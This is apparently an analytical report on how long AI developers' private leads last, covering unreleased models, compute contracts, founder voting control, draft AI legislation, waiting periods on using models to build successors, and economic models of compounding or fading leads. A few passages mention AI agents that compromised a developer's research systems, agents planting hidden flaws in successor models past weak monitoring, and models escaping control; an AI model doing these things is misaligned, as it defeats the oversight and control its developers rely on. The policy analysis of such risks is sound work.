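OpenAI warns that its progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because the tasks that agents do badly become the bottleneck, so these numbers do not mean that its research goes three times as fast. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. In a November update, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*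 (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

#### Models that staff think nobody should release

The gap may now be growing because of concerns about safety. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*). They described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and said that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and whether to train new ones at all.

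The sources were anonymous and gave no measurement of the gap, but public results support them. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with an unreleased research version of Claude. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed making such gaps visible. He published internal measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text and asked other developers to do the same. The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure of what comes next as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Scores are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text, and they show little about what a model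 can do after further training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

### How far behind rivals are

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) found that the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had also stayed roughly constant. These lags persisted despite a large difference in compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

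By August, open models had become good enough to take some of the leaders' business. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

Followers catch up partly by copying. They can hire researchers, work out a method from public hints, or train their own model on a leading model's answers, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The follower must be able to query the leading model, so a developer that keeps its best model private denies its rivals the cheapest way to catch up.

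Secrecy can also hide much of a lead. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. If the first of them needed four months, OpenAI had a lead of about 14 months, and the public saw only the last four. Estimates of how far rivals trail also miss the hidden part of a lead, because they compare models that outsiders can test.

A company can be a year ahead of the public and still be level with its closest competitor. The private leads of these two companies don't put either one far ahead of the other. Both have unreleased models that produce new mathematics, and in 2026 each separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

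### Contracts for chips

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Fortune reported that month. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn as much as it has committed to spend, though its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

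A long contract for chips is valuable while chips are scarce. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year for a data centre's capacity, and a shortage pushes the market price to $14 billion. Rivals with equally good models would then have to pay $4 billion a year more for the same computing. But if the price fell to $6 billion, the developer would overpay by $4 billion every year until the contract ended. If rivals' models were as good, its losses could be worse, because customers could switch and leave it paying for unused chips.

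The value of compute does not depend on any one model. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, and researchers moved other work onto about 85% of the freed chips. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new safety controls are introduced.

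This makes compute a better position than a finished model, which loses much of its value when a stronger one comes out. Compute also helps its holder build the next model, so it may prolong the lead as well as outlast it. But the companies that make chips and own data centres may profit most from the shortage. They can raise their prices when contracts come up for renewal, much as Apple could charge Google to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

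### Votes that do not depend on the model

The filing with which Anthropic went public on 26 October 2026 gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

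The founders' voting control depends less on technology than anything else Anthropic's leaders hold. If every rival matched Claude tomorrow, the founders would have as many votes as before, although the company would be worth less. The control also belongs to people rather than to the company, which makes it the closest parallel in AI to the seats of Venice's nobles, though a loose one. The founders' control lapses when too few of them remain, so they cannot pass it to their children simply by keeping the share in the family. They also do not choose most of the directors who can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive.

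Founders of many technology companies, including Meta and Google, have kept control through shares with extra votes. Anthropic's founders also have a safety argument for such shares, since they may one day want to delay a profitable model, and shareholders who could replace them might not allow it. The same votes would protect a founder who wanted to misuse the model, which makes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust an important safeguard. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the protection it offers is limited by the amendment procedure.

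In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held about 27%.

In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not run the company without its employees. Dependence on employees also limits what founders can do with their votes, but this limit would weaken if AI agents could do most of the employees' work.

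### A protocol that Anthropic gave away

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a shared way for AI assistants to connect to other software, such as a company's calendar or customer database. Without a shared protocol, each assistant needs a separate connection to each program, so five assistants and 200 programs would need 1,000 connections. With one, each assistant and each program needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 205 implementations.

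OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025. That December, Anthropic transferred it to a new foundation for AI agents under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI and the payments company Block helped set up the new foundation.

If rival models were as good as Claude, the protocol would probably help Anthropic's customers more than Anthropic. A business that has used it to connect its software to Claude can connect that software to a rival's assistant with little extra work, which makes switching easier. Bell did the opposite when it refused to connect its telephones with its competitors' telephones. But Anthropic's competitors had little reason to adopt a protocol that Anthropic could change to suit itself, and without them the protocol might never have become a standard.

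Anthropic may still have more experience with the protocol than anyone else, and some influence over its development. A developer could also rebuild switching costs in areas the protocol doesn't cover, for example by storing what an assistant has learned about a business in a form that other assistants can't read. A regulator would then need to ask whether customers can take that information with them.

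### Access for partners and governments

A developer with an unreleased model can decide who else gets to use it. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos. Mills describes a further step that some people favour, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders only products built with them.

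Developers have a good safety reason for this kind of selection, since a model that finds security flaws is more useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do. The selection also gives the developer influence over the applicants. A bank with early access can repair its systems sooner than its competitors and will not want to lose that access.

Most of that influence would disappear once other developers caught up, because the bank could switch to one of them. Some might survive through habit and trust, particularly in government, where a new supplier has to pass security checks and officials prefer people they already know. Microsoft and Amazon built lasting businesses with governments in this way, and few people regarded this as seizing power.

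#### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

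The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings even internally.

Three days earlier, three federal agencies had said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The NSA, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The companies' statement agreed with the three agencies' assessment, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took it as a strong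 sign that no catastrophe was imminent.

For some time, then, a few people at two companies and in one government knew about weaknesses that affected everyone else. Because the companies won't give dates, outsiders can't tell how long this lasted or who used the knowledge in the meantime. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two developers and the officials they consult.

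The companies did almost the opposite with their knowledge of what the owners of Crypto AG had done. They urged everyone to move to standards without the weakness, and brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods at once would have given them to attackers before anyone could switch, so the case for withholding them is good, but it gets weaker as more users complete the move.

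A secret of this kind would not give a developer a lasting position. It loses most of its value once people change their encryption, although messages already recorded might remain readable. Two companies also found such weaknesses at around the same time, and they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". The developers' relationship with officials could last, however. Officials who relied on Anthropic and OpenAI this time will probably call them first next time, and may listen to them on other subjects, including regulation.

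### Influence on the rules

The airlines' most valuable position was a licence that came from a law their own lawyer had drafted. AI developers have no such licence, but they are trying to shape the first federal law on frontier AI.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would need protections against political favouritism, so that officials could not punish a company they disliked.

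The developers also spend money on politics, though not all on the same side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI and raised about $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Unlike the airlines in 1938, the AI developers have not agreed on what they want from Congress, which makes it harder for them to get a law that protects them all.

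#### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

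Anthropic's draft AI bill made AI safety advocates furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. To Hashim, it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won. The draft could also have prevented stronger rules later, because Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly.

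Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that members of Congress had asked what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the ideas were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is willing to accept. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

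In an essay at the end of November, Amodei took a tougher line, arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leave states free to go further, and not shield companies that follow it from negligence suits. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The law may change again once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, expects to shape the debate.

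#### Is it regulatory capture?

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford, which would protect the leading developers from newcomers. They also accuse it of wanting weak rules to avoid stronger ones, a strategy that would protect those developers from the public.

Strict testing could help large developers because it costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If testing a model cost $10 million, Anthropic could pay for it with less than 0.1% of one quarter's revenue, while a start-up with $50 million would have to spend a fifth of its money. Amodei's compute threshold would exempt most small companies, though not a newcomer trying to build a frontier model. Unlike the airline law of 1938, the proposal would not automatically approve existing developers' models or require a newcomer to show that the public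 needed another one. The newcomer would still have to show that its model was safe.

The leaked draft better supports the second accusation, since a high bar for blocking models and limits on state law would have suited every frontier developer. But the charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Congress had not passed Anthropic's bill by early December, so policy had not yet moved in the industry's favour.

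The developers' safety reasons also deserve to be taken seriously. Amodei worked on the risks of AI as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices because they compete with it for staff and customers, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this influence doesn't justify the speedup if even the safest company's practices fall well short of what is needed. The newsletter essay *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* considers the charge that Amodei's warnings about AI protect his market position, and finds a genuine sense of duty a more convincing explanation for them.

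Looking at what each rule would do is more useful than judging the motives behind it, because motives are hard to establish from outside and a sincere person can still write a rule that helps their own company. The airlines' history suggests asking whether newcomers face tests that existing firms don't, whether the regulator can interpret a vague phrase in the industry's favour, and how easily a later Congress could undo the result.

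### Limits on using a model to build the next one

Amodei's plan addresses the private lead directly with a legal waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model for recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps its developer build a better one. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first and could become much longer.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version and postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These steps are some evidence that the company will accept delay for safety. Investors did not seem to find them costly, as Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

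The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel favors the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during that time. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), published on 2 December, he proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

The two rules would work differently for a company that finished a model on 1 January 2027 and needed two months to prepare it for release.

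| | Amodei's rule, at 90 days | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public gets the model | Whenever the company chooses, or never | 1 March |
| The company may use it to build the next model | From 1 April | From 30 May |

If the company decided never to release the model, Amodei's rule would still let it start using the model to build the successor in April, but Patel's rule would never allow this.

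#### Patel's argument

Patel expects the gap between developers' internal models and their released ones to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and agreements with cloud companies, which slows research on the next one. As models begin to replace office workers, each release may provoke the public or the government, while a model kept inside the company attracts less attention. A developer that expects to reach superintelligence soon also has less reason to care about this year's sales. Even if the delay before release stayed the same, faster progress would widen the gap in capability.

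Millions of people could find a public model's faults before it shaped its successor. Voters and governments would see what was coming, and no company could get far ahead using models that nobody else had. In Liberty, the underlying worry is whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses".

Some people at the companies would answer that their best models are too dangerous to release. Patel thinks a model that dangerous should not be building its successor either. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user getting help with a biological weapon, it probably can't catch thousands of agents planting hidden flaws in the next model. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems, and it paused part of its training for two weeks.

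#### Objections

A model could be safe enough for supervised research inside a company and still be too dangerous to sell. The public includes people who will spend weeks trying to trick a model into helping them make a weapon, while a company can choose which employees use the model and what they use it for. Patel therefore goes too far in claiming that making a model safe for the public is only part of what a company must do before letting it build a successor.

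His rule would also give developers a reason to release models too early. Today a company that has doubts about a model can hold it back and keep using it. Under Patel's rule, a company that held a model back would also have to stop using it for research, so executives would feel more pressure to call the safeguards good enough. A regulator that tested models before release could reduce this danger, so Patel's proposal is more attractive when combined with Amodei's testing.

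Patel's rule would also benefit foreign competitors. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that nobody else could use them to build better ones during the wait. But rivals could still train their own models on the public models' answers to ordinary questions. Amodei is unwilling to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and Patel's rule would give those states more to copy than Amodei's would.

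Both rules would be hard to enforce. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug may be using it to help build the next model, and a regulator could not tell without seeing inside the company. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could check how staff used a model, although they might struggle to keep track of thousands of agents.

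The only use of an unreleased model that either rule would limit is building its successor. During the wait, the company's staff could still use the model to design chips, plan an advertising campaign, negotiate contracts or draft legislation. Patel's rule would indirectly limit this private use for any company that wanted to keep improving its models, because the company would have to release each model before building the next. But an insider group satisfied with its current model could keep it private indefinitely.

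## Models of when an AI lead grows or fades

How long a private lead lasts depends on whether AI leads shrink on their own, as most technical leads have, or help their holders pull further ahead. If they grow, rivals may never match the leader's technology, and the leader has less need to turn its lead into a position that would outlast it.

There are serious arguments both that an AI lead would grow and that it would fade. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research and how easily rivals can copy the results. Some of the disagreement also comes from measuring capability in different ways.

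### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research institute RAND, presents a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the economies: how good their AI is, how widely they use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about 10%, 0.7 is about two to one, and 4.6 is about 100 to one.

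Left alone, gaps in technology, adoption and hardware each tend to close. Followers copy technology, the leader's businesses run out of new places to use AI, and other countries build their own chip factories and data centres. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI is worth using in more places, and developers learn from wider use how to improve it. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware.

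If hardware is plentiful, two equations give the yearly change once the initial head start is over:

- change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Hardware has a similar equation, in which the gap changes by λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
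| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

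In a scenario that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, λx and λz are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. Suppose the technology gap is 0.1. This adds 0.09 a year to the deployment gap, which also loses 20% of its size each year, so it grows until it reaches 0.45, where the gain and loss are equal. A deployment gap of 0.45 would add about 0.4 a year to the technology gap, while copying by the follower would remove only 0.02. The technology gap therefore grows, which widens the deployment gap and so adds still more to the technology gap.

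The general condition for a lead to grow is βρ > λxλz, where the left side is the strength of the loop between technology and use, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. In the flywheel scenario, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead grows. In the scaling wall scenario, wider use teaches developers little and rivals copy quickly. The left side is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades.

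#### When hardware is scarce

An economy can't use more AI than its chips can run. When hardware is the limit, the loop has to pass through income. Better AI makes the leader richer, the money buys hardware, the hardware lets it use more AI, and developers learn from the extra use. The lead then grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). The μ on the right appears because new hardware itself raises income, which pays for more hardware and so slows the closing of the hardware gap.

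Sytsma's own values for three scenarios give these results. Each cell shows the strength of the loop, then the strength of the forces against it.

| Scenario | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: grows | 0.09 against 0.02: grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: grows | 0.01 against 0.015: fades |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: fades | 0.0005 against 0.06: fades |

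Scarce hardware changes the outcome only in the stable-gap scenario, where the leader can't use its extra income to buy chips fast enough to keep the loop going. In the flywheel scenario, the leader can still buy chips fast enough, and the shortage hurts the follower more because the follower has less money to spend on them.

All these scenarios assume that λx is negative. If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, and the technology gap widens without help from deployment or hardware. Within Sytsma's ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow.

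### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges. The leader began each run with an advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted between 3 and 24 months and then faded. The table shows the position after 20 years. "Fast capital" means investment quickly follows productivity, and "slow capital" means it takes years to adjust.

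| Head start | Lead fades (fast capital) | 100-fold income gap (fast capital) | 100-fold income gap (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% of runs | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about 20% of runs, and the length of the head start made almost no difference to how often this happened. It did affect how far the leader got in 20 years. An economy that started level with its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become 100 times richer than that rival in the same period.

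In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These runs count as decisive in Sytsma's sense because the gap would keep widening, but a follower might not notice for a long time that it was losing.

Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Nearly all the others depended on the feedback loop through income and hardware. The pure flywheel, with plentiful hardware throughout, produced only two cases, because a leader that kept expanding its use of AI usually ran short of chips.

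Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest policy, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and new infrastructure. It averted the 100-fold gap in 92.8% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 11.5% of cases with it. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, even at full strength, averted the gap in only 19.3% of cases without self-improving AI and 0.8% with it.

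Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it began early. It fits the runs without self-improvement less well, because tripling the strength of denial there raised the share of extreme gaps averted from 30.1% to 92.8%, even though the follower had waited until the leader was five times richer.

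These policies also require the follower to control something the leader needs. The United States and its allies make the best AI chips, so the country now leading in AI is also the one best able to deny chips to others.

### How much the assumptions decide

The simulations' percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so the 46% figure should not be read as the real-world chance that a three-month lead makes one economy 100 times richer than another. Sytsma drew λx at random, with equal probability, from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so AI leads reinforced themselves by assumption in the 62.5% of runs where λx was positive.

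Whether a run reached a 100-fold gap depended mostly on the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these (roughly 78%) reached that gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only 82 (about 5%) did.

The evidence for that number is thin. Sytsma bases the lower end of the range on studies that measure how quickly research loses value. For the upper end, Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. This gives an upper end of about 0.5. If a tenth of the speedup stayed with the leader, the upper end would be 0.21, and about 41% of the draws would be positive instead of 62.5%.

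Sytsma's equations also rest on the assumption that catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma acknowledges that the lead would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very large size, if followers gained more from copying when they were further behind. China's growth since the 1980s suggests that countries far behind can grow quickly by adopting existing technology.

Sytsma's model leaves out other options that followers have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a state could steal the leader's AI model or sabotage its data centres. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while stopping the best-resourced states would take level five. They also point out that very fast self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. Sytsma assumes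 that AI stays under control.

The model treats each bloc as a single actor, which is its largest limitation when applied to an insider group. An economy could become 100 times richer than its rival while the benefits went to its shareholders, its government or its whole population, depending, as Sytsma notes, on who owns and deploys the AI. The equations do not include a company's competitors in the same country, or the board and officials who could take its models away. Runs with self-improving AI also took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap, so they are little help in judging what anyone could do in the first six months.

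### The case for fading

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to training spending diminish so steeply that even an exponentially growing budget eventually buys very little advantage over a "meek" model, one trained on a small, fixed budget.

The measure used is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The rest falls in proportion to C^−0.155, where C is effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms). Cheaper hardware and better algorithms multiply the effective compute that a dollar buys by 3.9 each year for everyone. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

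If both developers start with $1,000 and an avoidable loss of 100, the gap between them widens for a little over three years at these growth rates and then shrinks.

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's avoidable loss | Meek developer's avoidable loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 29 | 53 | 24 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.7 | 12 | 10 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.2 | 4.2 | 4 |

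By year 15, the leader is spending 195 million times as much as its rival, but its advantage is only a sixth of what it was in year three. No company could continue like this for long, because after 20 years its budget would about equal the world's economic output.

People who only want to run models, not train them, catch up even sooner in this analysis. The price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen at least ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for much larger models.

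Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for this pattern in real data. Models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (fragments of words) had been closing in on the best models, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. The researchers also doubt that their argument applies to AI that learns by trial and error or from data it has generated. Such a model isn't limited to imitating human writing, so its abilities may not level off in the same way.

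#### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, some of the same researchers found that the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a measure has a maximum, as a test score does at 100%, the gap between a meek developer and the leader always shrinks to nothing in the end. If the measure has no maximum, the gap may persist or grow forever.

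One measure of an ability can even show a lead growing while another measure of the same ability shows it shrinking. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and an AI fails the task if it makes a mistake on any of them. The table shows how often each developer's AI would complete a ten-step task, and the longest task it would complete half the time.

| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
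| Errors per step, now | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Ten-step task completed | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Errors per step, later | 0.1% | 0.001% | |
| Ten-step task completed | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1 point |
| Longest task at 50% success | 693 steps | 69,314 steps | 68,621 steps |

A customer with only ten-step tasks would soon have no reason to pay for the leader's AI, while one with a 50,000-step project would have no alternative to it. Reliability improves slowly with training compute, though. On the usual estimates of how loss falls with compute, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much.

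A measure without a maximum can still favour the meek developer if it grows slowly enough with compute. The dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose that the follower's compute rises from 10^10 to 10^100 units while the leader's rises from 10^20 to 10^200. On a measure that grows with log C, the follower goes from 10 to 100 and the leader from 20 to 200, so the gap widens from 10 to 100. On a measure that grows with log log C, the follower goes from 1 to 2 and the leader from 1.3 to 2.3, so the gap stays at 0.3. On any steadily growing measure that rises more slowly than log log C, the gap disappears.

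Chess illustrates both kinds of measure. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer has no advantage over a phone against human players. More computing power may still help against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues add that some rewards, such as a government contract with a single winner, go entirely to whoever is best, so even a tiny lead would be enough to win them.

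The proofs concern the long run. A gap that must eventually close may first widen for years. If the leader keeps its better algorithms secret, it can delay convergence on a bounded measure, but it can't prevent it as long as some progress reaches everyone. An insider group with a model nobody else has would be acting during that delay.

#### Abiri on the durable lead

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a more practical case that AI leads fade. Some politicians and companies, in the United States and elsewhere, want to relax safety rules so that their country can win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) objects that this makes sense only if a temporary speedup produces a lasting lead, and that the record suggests it doesn't.

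The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

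Abiri gives several reasons why an AI lead can fade. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in under two years. Developers published the weights of many models, and researchers took what they knew with them when they changed jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best, though its total development costs were probably much higher.

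The MMLU result is weak evidence because models were approaching the maximum score, so the gap had to shrink. The convergence on Chatbot Arena is stronger evidence because its ratings have no fixed maximum. But those ratings come from people comparing short answers, who may stop noticing improvements that would matter in a week-long research project. The steady seven-month lag that Epoch AI later estimated is more consistent with a lead that is continually renewed than with one that is disappearing.

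Abiri concludes that AI advantages last for months, not decades. That is a strong argument against a country giving up safety rules to gain an advantage, since the rules would still be gone long after the advantage had faded. It is less reassuring about whether a country could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting position, because a position obtained in those months could outlast them.

### The case for compounding

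*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, the developer with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so any gap can only grow. In Sytsma's terms, they are sure that λx will become positive.

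Anthropic made a testable prediction in a pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By December 2026 that had not clearly happened. Anthropic and OpenAI were close to each other, and open models were taking some of their business. But AI had only recently begun to do a large share of the companies' research, so a supporter could argue that the prediction was only beginning to be tested.

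#### One country outgrowing the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies a similar argument to whole economies, though its author, Tom Davidson, calls the ideas speculative. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change. But if AI can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to make more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets bigger.

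Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y0/(1 − kY0t) for an economy's size at time t, where Y0 is its starting size and k is a constant. If k is 0.01, two economies of sizes 2 and 1 would grow to 4 and 1.33 after 25 years, a ratio of three, and to 10 and 1.67 after 40 years, a ratio of six. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy after 50 years, so it can hold only until growth meets some physical limit. Davidson also mentions that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

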